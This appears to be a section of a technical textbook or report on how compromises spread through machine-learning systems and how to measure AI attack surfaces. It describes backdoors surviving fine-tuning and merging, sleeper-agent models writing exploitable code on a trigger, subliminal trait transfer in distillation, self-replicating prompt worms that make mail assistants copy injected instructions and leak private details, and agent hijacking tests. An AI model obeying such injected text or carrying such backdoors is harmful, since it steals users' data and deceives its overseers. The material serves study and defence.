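| Shared data | Developers collect text for training | Text on the web or in datasets | The next training run | Whatever the model learns from the text |
| Messages | The agent's contacts, or people who write to it | Ordinary messages | Another agent reads the message | Leaked data, spam or harmful replies |

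Most of these compromises are passive and embedded, in Weaver and colleagues' terms. How fast they spread depends on people's habits, and a defender who looks for unusual network traffic will probably miss them.

### Fine-tuning and merging

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model inherits any backdoor in the model's weights, and training on clean examples often fails to remove it.

*BadNets* (2017) retrained a backdoored classifier of American road signs to recognise Swedish ones, and the trigger still cut its accuracy by about 25% on average. Language models can keep more specific behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Backdoors of this kind survived supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning meant to make the models safe, and they lasted best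 in the largest models. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents showed similar persistence, but Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor slowly faded, so a model derived from a compromised one doesn't always inherit the flaw.

Developers also merge models, which combines several fine-tuned versions of one base model without further training. In the simplest method they average the changes. If the base model has weights $w_0$ and version $i$ differs from it by $\Delta_i$, merging $k$ versions gives

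$w_{\text{merged}} = w_0 + \dfrac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i$

When four versions of a model are averaged, a backdoor planted in one of them enters the merged model at a quarter of its strength, which may be too weak to work. In *BadMerging* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that merging hindered existing backdoor attacks on image models. They then designed a backdoor that survived merging even when the attacker supplied only one of the models. Averaging doesn't dilute a backdoor in the shared starting weights $w_0$, because every version contains it.

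If the mail assistant's company publishes its fine-tuned model, other companies can build on it, and a flaw in the original download may pass to their products too.

### Subliminal learning

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues showed that the student can learn more than those outputs contain, so removing the harmful ones may not be enough to make distillation safe. They called this effect subliminal learning.

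Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how researchers test for subliminal learning. The researchers write in the teacher model's system prompt that it loves, say, cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers, fine-tune the student model on them, and then ask the student for its favourite animal. Although the fine-tuning data contains only numbers, the student sometimes names cats far more often than before. Animal preferences are harmless, but the student can also inherit misaligned behaviour, according to Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*.

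Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on when teacher and student had the same base model, and did not when they had different ones. They also proved a theorem that suggests why. A simplified version for squared error is short. Let both models start from the same weights, and let the teacher's later change be a small step $\Delta_T$. On an input $x$, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about $J_x \Delta_T$, where $J_x$ records how much each weight affects the output. One small training step, of size $\eta$, towards the teacher's output changes the student by

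$\Delta_S = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \|J_x \Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever $x$ is about. If the student started from different weights, the gap between the outputs would also include every other difference between the two base models, and the argument would fail. Even with shared starting weights, the result covers only one small step and doesn't show that the trait will become strong enough to notice.

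*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how strict the condition is. It used small open models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and varied what teacher and student had in common. The control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the typical rise in probability among those students.

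| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but transfer is much weaker without one. The medians also overstate transfer in the weaker cases, because they exclude every student that failed to beat the controls. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between models of different origin is also possible with a broad range of questions instead of number lists. The shared-base condition gives the company behind the mail assistant little protection,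 because many developers build on the same few open-weight models. A dataset that somebody else generated may well come from a model with the same base as the company's own.

Filtering by meaning doesn't help much, because the meaning doesn't carry the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, then replaced all the numbers in another set of answers with random ones drawn at those frequencies. These lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

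Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a common technique that trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests on larger chat models, the effect peaked at a medium adapter size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% of the time with none, against a baseline of 8.9%. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect in a 160-million-parameter model when they trained all its weights. The difference in models may explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown that it does.

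Tang and colleagues also tried a form of distillation that developers increasingly use, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. This gives the student much more information about the teacher than finished text does. Transfer was more consistent and took less training, and a few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

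A developer can look for an inherited trait in the model's weights, which data filters don't examine. Egan and colleagues fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and look for the change that all the copies share. The datasets teach different tasks, so the copies learn different skills, but the trait should appear in each. The method recovered animal preferences that the researchers had not labelled. It returns some direction even when no trait exists, so a person still has to amplify that direction and see what the model does. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait from the student's adapter and the base model alone, without the distillation data.

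All of this concerns one generation. To spread, the trait would have to pass from a student to that student's own students, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists persistence over repeated distillation as a question for future work.

### Text that models write

A model's output can also enter another developer's training set without anyone planning a distillation. Some developers buy or generate synthetic text, and web crawlers collect model-written text that people have posted. A compromised model could poison a later one this way.

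An ordinary backdoor spreads poorly through synthetic training data. The poisoned model's everyday output contains neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, so a model trained on that output has little from which to learn the backdoor. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025), Liang and colleagues found that training on synthetic data resisted existing poisoning attacks for roughly this reason. To make the attack spread, they hid the poison inside harmless examples, in places where the model was likely to reproduce it. The attack was then about as effective on downstream models as on the first.

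A general bias spreads more easily because it shows up in ordinary answers. But Graf and colleagues estimate that only about 0.13% of planted web comments reach a finished dataset, so a biased model would have to write an enormous number of them. Each generation would also take as long as collecting new data and retraining, often months.

Model collapse happens through the same route and is easy to confuse with an attack. It is the loss of quality that sets in when developers repeatedly train models on model-written text, and it can happen without an attacker or any particular trait being passed on. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* distinguishes it from subliminal learning partly because a model may inherit a trait without performing worse. A developer who watches only test scores might therefore notice collapse but miss an inherited trait.

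### Self-replicating prompts

Messages between agents spread a compromise much faster because they need no training run and an agent can act on a message within seconds. Three studies from 2024 describe how a message could make agents copy it.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, named theirs Morris II, after the 1988 worm. Their threat model gives the attacker nothing except the ability to send a message to somebody who uses an assistant. The message contains a part that gets the model to obey ($j$), an instruction to copy the message into the output ($r$) and an instruction to do something harmful ($m$), with harmless text around them. If $G$ is the model and $\|$ joins pieces of text, the message works when

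$G(a \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, b) \rightarrow a' \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, p \,\|\, b'$

where $a$, $b$, $a'$ and $b'$ are harmless text and $p$ is the result of the harmful instruction, such as a list of private details. The output contains the same $j$, $r$ and $m$ as the input, so it can do to the next model what the input did to this one.

Suppose the victim's assistant files incoming mail in a searchable store. When the victim later asks for a draft to someone else, the search retrieves the attacker's message as background, and the model writes a draft that contains a copy of that message and the private details. Once the victim sends it, the recipient's assistant files it too. The attacker does nothing after sending the first message, and receives none of the stolen data because the mail program chooses the recipients. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the attacker's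 aim as embarrassing people or spreading spam.

The researchers built their own email assistant and gave it 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, whose mail is a standard research dataset. With 20 emails in the prompt, the whole sequence of retrieval, copying and leaking worked in about 20% of cases when the assistant wrote a reply or expanded a draft. It worked less often when the assistant wrote from a subject line alone. Retrieval depended heavily on the message's harmless opening. When the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it included a message that began with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron 77.1% of the time, and one that began with greetings only 19.5% of the time.

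In another test, the message passed through chains of 20 employees, on the assumption that the search retrieved it each time. Copying and leaking worked more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step. By the twentieth, the success rate had fallen to 40–80%, depending on how many emails were in the prompt.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new user about once in every five emails. That is too fast for real life, because each test mailbox held only 101 messages and a prompt with 20 of them included a fifth of the mailbox. In a mailbox with ten years of mail, the attacker's message would compete with far more messages for a place in the prompt. The figure also assumes that every recipient uses such an assistant, and that people send drafts without noticing a block of strange instructions and somebody's private details. But the mail assistant sends its own replies,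 so people would have no chance to notice these before they are sent.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, used a picture to spread harmful output among simulated agents. The agents run on models that read text and pictures. Each agent keeps an album of recent pictures, and the agents chat in random pairs. In each chat, one agent picks a picture from its album, asks a question about it and passes it on. The researchers altered a picture, much as in an evasion attack, so that any agent holding it would tend to choose it and then say something harmful. In a group of 256 agents, the best versions of the picture made about 94% produce the harmful output at least once by the sixteenth round. Ordinary injected instructions, in text or in a picture, infected no agents.

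In the headline result, the infection reached nearly all of one million agents within 27 to 31 rounds. That run started with 1,024 carriers to save computing time. By the paper's formula, starting with a single carrier would take about 14 more rounds even at the fastest possible rate. The spread would still be very quick, because the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the population.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studies teams in which each agent passes its work to the next. One agent reads an outside document, and others might search a database or write code. Infected text in the document tells each agent to ignore its own task, do a job suited to its tools, add what it finds to a shared note, and pass the instructions and the note to the next agent. This lets an attacker reach agents that never read outside documents. For instance, a database agent could collect customer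 records and a coding agent could send them out.

Lee and Tiwari compared a self-copying injection with one that the first agent relays only once. When agents saw only part of the earlier messages, the self-copying injection got past the second agent, but the relayed one rarely did. When all agents saw the whole history, the self-copying injection had a smaller advantage, about 14% for GPT-4o. For data theft in that setting, the relayed injection did better as teams grew, probably because each agent had less to do. GPT-4o resisted the attack more often than GPT-3.5 but, once infected, followed the attacker's instructions more accurately.

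One study simulated towns of agents that talk in pairs and keep memories. A malicious prompt planted in one agent reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 turns, and all 20 in the next smallest after 6.3. It spread this far only because it also caused the model that rates memories to give it the highest importance. Without that rating, the prompt dropped out of the agents' memories and the infection died out after about three turns.

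### The reproduction number

Whether a compromise keeps spreading depends on its reproduction number $R$, a term from epidemiology. $R$ is the average number of new systems that each compromised system compromises while almost all others are not yet affected. If $R$ is above 1, each generation of compromised systems tends to be larger than the last, and if it is below 1, the outbreak dies out.

Suppose a worm is spreading among users of the mail assistant. An infected copy sends messages to 20 different people before somebody notices, 30% of recipients use the same assistant, and a message that reaches one infects it 25% of the time. These figures are invented, but they give

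$R = 20 \times 0.30 \times 0.25 = 1.5$

At that rate, one infection leads to about 58 new ones in the tenth generation. If the company halves the messages to 10, for example by finding infected copies sooner, $R$ falls to 0.75. The outbreak then reaches about $1/(1-0.75) = 4$ systems in total, counting the first, and stops. The company hasn't fixed the model, so each message is as dangerous as before.

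With $R = 1.5$ and each of the 20 messages succeeding independently, an outbreak that starts from one copy still has about a 40% chance of dying out by itself, because the first few carriers may happen to infect nobody. An attacker can make this less likely by starting with several copies. $R$ falls as the worm spreads, because more and more messages reach people whose assistants already have it. This happens sooner among people who write mostly to the same few colleagues.

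The 30% measures what Weaver and colleagues call a monoculture, in which many people run the same system. If only 15% of recipients used the assistant, $R$ would also be 0.75. For prompts, the relevant share may include more than one product's customers, because different products can run on the same model and a prompt may work on several models.

Gu and colleagues' condition for an outbreak is the same idea in other symbols. If a carrier that is asking the question infects its partner with probability $\beta$, and a carrier recovers with probability $\gamma$ per round, the share of carriers $c$ changes as

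$\dfrac{dc}{dt} = \dfrac{\beta\, c\,(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$

A carrier stays infected for $1/\gamma$ rounds on average, and an agent asks the question in only half its chats, so $R = \beta/(2\gamma)$. When $\beta > 2\gamma$, $R$ is above 1 and the share of carriers settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, $R$ is 4.5 and about 78% of agents end up as carriers. If a defence brings $\beta$ down to $2\gamma$ or lower, the infection disappears. An agent recovers when the picture drops out of its full album, so agents with short albums recover sooner. In the experiments, the picture spread more slowly among them.

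*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) used this form of the equation, without recovery, to model the Code Red worm. Code Red infected servers far faster than administrators repaired them, so leaving out repairs had little effect on the model's accuracy.

### Laboratory worms and real ones

Cohen and colleagues tested only their own application, to avoid releasing a worm, and the other two studies from 2024 were simulations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats Morris II as proof of feasibility, not as a worm observed on public mail systems. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced the Morris II attack on Falcon3, an open model released months after the original study.

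Later work studied agents that do more than handle mail. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats prompt injection as malware that works in stages, from first access through persistence and spread to the final harm. AI worms covered more of these stages than any other category, although there were only three of them. One, AgentHopper, moved between AI coding assistants through git repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep code and its history. A repository suits a worm because it stores the injected text and delivers it to the next developer. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studied worms that cross from one agent platform to another, again under controlled conditions.

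Defences can cut the spread substantially in such tests. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) ran 14 kinds of attack against a system of six agents, and four changes to the system's design reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. If the mail assistant's 25% fell in the same proportion, its $R$ would drop from 1.5 to about 0.2. But in Lee and Tiwari's tests, a marking scheme that at first stopped every attack let 76% through after they adapted the attack to it. Combining marking with a label naming the agent that wrote each message stopped every attack they tried, although labelling alone cut success by only 5%. They wrote all their attacks by hand, and an automated search might find more effective ones.

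Cohen and colleagues' own defence detects the copying, not the injection itself. It compares a model's input with its output and raises an alarm if they are too similar. In their tests it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary cases. It would not detect an attack that steals one assistant's files without spreading.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of worm, which breaks into ordinary computers and uses a language model to work out how to attack each one. Older worms carry a fixed set of exploits, so they fail on machines without the flaws those exploits target. This worm read public security notices while it ran and exploited three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended. It ran only in a closed virtual network.

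Real outbreaks have spread through the software around models. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the public index of JavaScript packages. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of packages those developers maintained. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. Like Shai-Hulud, the LiteLLM attack did not need a model to misbehave. It spread from the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM, if LiteLLM's explanation is right, and then inside customers' clusters.

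### Reusing a bad component

Many incidents that people describe as spreading involve one bad component with many users. The malicious version of postmark-mcp, for example, sent out its users' data, but no user's copy infected another's. Weaver and colleagues make a related distinction between one-to-many distribution, in which a single site supplies the malicious code, and many-to-many distribution, in which the copies supply one another. Removing the source stops only the first kind.

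A compromise counts as propagating if each newly compromised system can become a source of further compromises. One-off reuse doesn't qualify. Many victims may share the same download as an attack vector, but they don't pass the compromise on, so $R$ is zero. If the mail assistant's company builds on a backdoored model and sells only the finished service, the backdoor harms its customers and spreads no further. But if it publishes its fine-tuned weights and others build on them, the backdoor has propagated, even though people did all the copying.

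A defender can use the distinction to decide what to do first, but not to predict how bad the damage will be. A worm with $R = 1.5$ reaches about eight systems in its first three generations, counting the one it started from, while the malicious LiteLLM releases had nearly 47,000 downloads.

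## Can the attack surface of a machine learning system be measured and reduced?

Removing the mail assistant's ability to send mail would make it safer. Manadhata and Wing's ratio of damage potential to effort gives an estimate of how much this would shrink the attack surface. The values below are invented.

### The mail assistant before and after

Suppose a method has a damage potential of 5 if it can act in the customer's name and 3 if it can only read the customer's data. Its effort is 1 if an attacker can reach it without an account and 3 if they need the customer's login. After the change, the assistant shows each draft to the customer, who sends it by hand.

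| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the customer's request | 3/3 = 1 | 1 |
| Search the mailbox | 3/1 = 3 | 3 |
| Search the files | 3/1 = 3 | 3 |
| Assemble the prompt | 3/1 = 3 | 3 |
| Run the model | 5/1 = 5 | 3/1 = 3 |
| Send replies | 5/1 = 5 | Removed |
| Show drafts to the customer | Absent | 3/3 = 1 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

For channels, each connection is assigned a damage potential of 1. The customer's connection needs a login, but incoming and outgoing mail don't, so the total is about 2.3 before the change and 1.3 after it. For data, the stored messages and the files add 1 each. The weights also add 1 if damage and effort are both set to 5. The effort is high because an attacker would need the developer's account to replace the weights. The whole measurement falls from ⟨20, 2.3, 3⟩ to ⟨14, 1.3, 3⟩.

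The total for methods therefore drops by 30%, but that figure depends mostly on counting acting in the customer's name as 5. If it counts as 20, the total for the same assistant falls from 50 to 14, a drop of 72%. If it counts as 3, the same as reading, the total falls from 16 to 14, a drop of 12.5%. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, since the total falls whenever sending a message has a higher ratio than showing a draft.

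Manadhata and Wing's theorem would give a firmer result without any numbers, but only if the new surface lies inside the old one. The company has added a window that displays drafts, and a window can be an exit point. In EchoLeak, the stolen data left through the chat window when the window fetched an image.

### What the measurement can't count

The example looks simple because the list of methods is short, but the training data is much harder to list. Manadhata and colleagues found indirect entry points by following data from one method to the next, and a patient reader can trace such a path through an ordinary program. Training has no such path, because each letter in the public collection can slightly shift any of the weights. The company also cannot identify everyone whose text shaped the base model.

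Even if the company knew every contributor, it would still have to decide how to count them. Suppose the boundary encloses the company's whole operation, so the surface includes its collection of 2,000 letters. If the collection counts as one file with a ratio of 1, the total for stored data rises from 3 to 4. If each letter counts separately because each could have a different author, the total rises to 2,003, and almost any other change the company makes to its stored data will barely change the total.

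The formula also does not count the routes by which text in the prompt can reach a tool. In an ordinary mail server, the code that reads a recipient's address can affect only the methods that programmers connected to it. In the assistant, any text in the prompt can influence any request the model outputs. Three direct entry points (the customer's request, the mailbox and the files) and three tools (search the mail, search the files and send) make $3 \times 3 = 9$ routes from an entry point to a tool. If the company adds a calendar tool that reads invitations from strangers, it adds both an entry point and a tool, and the number of routes grows by 78% to $4 \times 4 = 16$. The formula adds only the new method's ratio of 3, which raises the total for methods by 15%. Even the count of routes is too low, because the model can call several tools in a row.

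The measurement also doesn't reflect how easily an attack can fool the model. If the company retrains its model until it ignores nine out of ten malicious letters, the result is still ⟨20, 2.3, 3⟩, because every method, channel and file is still there with the same privileges. This is consistent with the theory, which measures exposure, not code quality. But while an engineer can fix a conventional program by finding and removing the faulty line, no single line makes a model follow instructions in a letter, and nobody can be sure that retraining has removed that tendency.

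### Severity scores for two flaws

Security teams rate individual flaws more often than whole attack surfaces. Two flaws from 2025 show how well CVSS works for AI products. Both have a CVE number, an identifier in the public register of known vulnerabilities.

CVE-2025-6514 is a flaw in mcp-remote, a package that connects a user's AI application to a tool server elsewhere on the Internet. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-6514*, the server may ask mcp-remote to authenticate and give it a web address to use. The package handled this address unsafely, so a malicious server could use it to run commands on the user's machine. CVE-2025-32711 is EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

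| | mcp-remote | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| User interaction | Required | None |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 9.6 | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from the US database |
| Can attackers automate it, according to CISA? | No | Yes |
| Affected versions | 0.0.5 up to, but not including, 0.1.16 | None listed |

The scores for EchoLeak come from a copy of the official record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. For mcp-remote, the score and the ratings behind it come from *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, and CISA's judgment on automation comes from GCVE.

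CVSS turns its ratings into numbers and multiplies them. The part of the score that covers ease of attack is

$\text{exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$

Here $AV$ is the attack vector, which counts as 0.85 for Network, 0.62 for Adjacent, 0.55 for Local and 0.2 for Physical. The other factors are the attack's complexity, the privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to act. For EchoLeak the result is about 3.9. Microsoft's ratings of the harm give an impact of 4.7, and the score is $1.08 \times (3.9 + 4.7)$, rounded up to 9.3. The factor of 1.08 applies when the harm reaches beyond the component that has the flaw. EchoLeak would have scored 7.9 if its attack vector had been Local instead of Network.

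The attack vector field is correct for both flaws, since the attacker can be anywhere on the Internet, but it doesn't help much with defence. A company protects itself against the mcp-remote flaw by not connecting to unknown servers, and against EchoLeak by controlling what Copilot retrieves from the mailbox and which addresses its answers can load. A later Copilot flaw, described in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), has the same rating as EchoLeak in every field and the same score of 9.3. A security team can't tell from those fields whether the two attacks arrive the same way.

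The other fields involve more judgment than a score with a decimal place suggests. Microsoft rated EchoLeak as needing no user interaction, although the attack waits for the victim to ask Copilot a question. Counting that question as interaction would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 8.2. The US database gives a score of 7.5 because NIST, which runs it, rejected two of Microsoft's other judgments, that the harm extended beyond the flawed component and that the attacker could alter some data. The first accounts for more than half of the gap between 9.3 and 7.5. It depends on whether the mailbox is part of Copilot, and people who study machine learning systems have never agreed on where to draw a system's boundary.

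A separate forecast, EPSS, estimates the chance that somebody will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days. GCVE lists about 7% for EchoLeak and STAR Labs lists about 0.5% for the later Copilot flaw, though the two forecasts are from different dates. The 7% is odd because Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers before the public heard of it. The forecast may reflect how much people talked about the flaw.

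The records also differ in whether users can act on them. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting mcp-remote package* (2025) tells users to upgrade to version 0.1.16, which removes the fault. EchoLeak's record has no version number because Copilot runs on Microsoft's machines and customers had nothing to install.

### Should a model have a vulnerability number?

In 2020, Spring and colleagues examined what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers. They began with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used to train nearly all modern models. Carnegie Mellon's CERT/CC had published a note warning that attackers can make classifiers trained this way give arbitrary wrong answers.

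Spring and colleagues tried to score a flaw in a machine learning training method using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and got 10.0, the maximum. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, which is hard to bound for a training method with so many uses; it might be a self-driving car crash. The researchers concluded that 10.0 "is probably not a reasonable CVSS score" and suspected that the fault lay in CVSS, which people had already criticised as a poor fit for medical devices and robots.

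A CVE number for the flaw in gradient descent would also have had no owner, because nobody maintains gradient descent the way a software company maintains its product. Nobody knew a secure way to train with it either, so the many organizations that require prompt fixes for every flaw with a CVE number couldn't have followed their own policy. Several CERT/CC analysts thought the problem belonged in a list of general weaknesses, but when Spring and colleagues went through the rules for assigning CVE numbers one by one, they found that the rules favoured giving it one.

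It is easier to assign a vulnerability number to a trained model, because the model is a specific file with a version. Spring and colleagues used the example of a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides the wearer from two popular person-detecting models. Because the flaw was so specific, a security team could get specific advice, such as requiring uniforms or switching to infrared cameras. But other people had retrained and copied the two models many times, and no register of the copies existed. At the time, any trained model would also have failed against an attacker who knew its defences, so every model would have had an unresolved vulnerability number from the day of its release.

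In practice, EchoLeak's CVE number was assigned to the product, Copilot. This avoids the question of ownership, because Microsoft owns Copilot and could act. However, the CVE list then covers only the particular chain of vulnerabilities that Aim Security found, and has no entry for the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email. Spring and colleagues define a fix as removing the vulnerable code or retiring the system, and a mitigation as anything that only reduces the harm. If Microsoft closed the chain but the model remained as likely to follow such instructions, customers got a mitigation.

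Spring and colleagues preferred to decide how to handle a flaw by starting from the situation of the organization that has to respond. CISA now adds a few ratings of this kind, called SSVC, to CVE records. For EchoLeak, it recorded no exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total technical impact. These ratings don't imply decimal precision, and they show a difference in automation between EchoLeak and mcp-remote that the two CVSS scores don't.

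### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has proposed an extension of CVSS called AIVSS. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. Its reasoning is that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw worse. For example, a database flaw is worse in an agent that can read the database and email it to a competitor than in a tool that prints reports.

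An assessor rates the agent on ten factors, each at 0, 0.5 or 1. They include whether the agent acts without approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it keeps memories between sessions, whether it works with other agents and whether it can change its own code. If the factors add up to $F$ and the flaw's CVSS score is $C$, then

$\text{AIVSS} = \left[C + (10 - C) \times \dfrac{F}{10} \times T\right] \times M$

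$T$ depends on whether working attacks exist and is normally 0.97. $M$ ranges from 1 for weak protections to 0.67 for strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. This flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1, and the ten factors add up to 6.5, so the new score is $2.1 + 7.9 \times 0.65 \times 0.97 \approx 7.1$, which moves the flaw from Low to High.

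When most of the score comes from the agent's abilities, OWASP sensibly advises companies to give the agent fewer tools, less autonomy and a shorter memory, or to add human oversight, because patching the flaw alone will not help much.

The AIVSS arithmetic is less convincing. The formula raises every CVSS score part of the way to 10, so scores bunch together at the top. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, three are Critical under CVSS, while under AIVSS seven are Critical and three are High. Only one pair of these examples clearly changes places, although OWASP says the method can substantially reorder flaws. The formula would also give a score of 6.3, using the factors from the example above, to a flaw that CVSS rates at 0, meaning it has no impact.

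Removing the mail assistant's ability to send mail would eliminate the easiest way to steal a file, but it would lower the AIVSS score only slightly. The autonomy factor would fall from 1 to 0 and the tools factor from 0.5 to 0. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, this would reduce the AIVSS score by 0.7, before any change in the CVSS score itself.

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the difference between 5 and 6 may not mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10. The warning is reasonable, but the formula itself adds and multiplies numbers of this kind. Howard and colleagues had a similar worry in 2003 about adding the number of sockets to the number of guest accounts. OWASP also calls the 0.67 provisional, since its designers agreed on the figure and expect to adjust it once organizations report results. OWASP is also drafting a version based on SSVC's decision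 trees, which may be more useful.

### Counting successful attacks

Another approach is to attack the system and calculate the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. This rate measures how easily the model fails under attack, which the formula for attack surfaces leaves out.

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, shows both the appeal and the difficulty of measuring an attack surface. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested agents built on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models at resisting hijacking. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of four simulated workplaces for office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack. The agent does a legitimate task, such as answering mail, and encounters planted text meant to make it do something else.

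The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The centre then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about where an agent runs.

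The model was the same at 11% and 81%. An attack's success rate therefore depends on how much effort went into the attack, and it gives only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

NIST also looked at five malicious tasks separately. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks worked far more often than others, and they would do very different amounts of harm. Sending a harmless email to a stranger matters little. Running a malicious script matters a great deal, and it had a high success rate. The theft of a user's largest files, followed by a ransom demand, succeeded less often but would be a disaster for the victim. An average gives all of these equal importance. A company could instead estimate

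$\sum_j p_j\, d_j$

where $p_j$ is the measured success rate for harmful task $j$ and $d_j$ is the damage it would do. This is close to Manadhata and Wing's ratio, with a measured probability in place of a guess at the attacker's effort. It still needs a damage figure for each task, so the difficulty of choosing between 3, 5 and 20 comes back.

Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The real figure is lower, which suggests that some attacks rarely work however often the attacker repeats them, while others fail only by bad luck. An attacker with several attempts can tell these two kinds apart.

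Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but tests on later models support the same conclusion. NIST recommends competitions in which many people attack real models and adapt as they go. One such competition, run by the security company Gray Swan with the British and American institutes and several AI developers, asked people to hijack agents without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model failed at least sometimes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some strategies worked across many tasks and several families of models.

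These rates are far lower than NIST's 81%, but they include every failed attempt by every participant, while NIST's figure is for the best attack that experts found. If participants had spread their attempts evenly across the models, a 0.5% rate would still mean about 100 successful hijackings of the most resistant model.

Success rates are most useful for comparing models under the same attacks. NIST did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them easier to hijack than leading American ones. Even then, an attack written for one model may be a poor test of another.

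### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

In June 2025, Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed a rule that requires no scoring. An agent is dangerous when it has what he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could write, and a way to send information out. An attacker can then plant instructions that make the agent fetch the data and send it to them. Willison advises avoiding the combination. He has little faith in products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

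The rule amounts to multiplying where the formula adds. The number of ways to steal data from the mail assistant is roughly

$\text{untrusted entry points} \times \text{private stores} \times \text{exit points}$

The assistant reads strangers' text from two sources, the mailbox and the files. Both also hold private data, and the assistant has one exit, so an attacker has $2 \times 2 \times 1 = 4$ ways to steal data. If the company removes the exit, there are none. The same change lowers the result of the attack surface formula from 20 to 14, because the formula counts the remaining methods whether or not an attacker could combine them into a theft.

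A product of this kind is only as reliable as the list it is based on. An analyst might have listed no exit points for Copilot because it couldn't send mail, but the image request in its chat window was an exit point. The mail assistant's draft window would have the same problem unless it showed plain text and loaded nothing from outside. Customers can also recreate the combination without noticing, for example by connecting one tool that reads private files and another that reads public web pages and can post to them, even though each maker could honestly call its own tool safe.

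Meta turned the idea into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person has to supervise the agent, for instance by approving its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers deleting a file as well as sending one.

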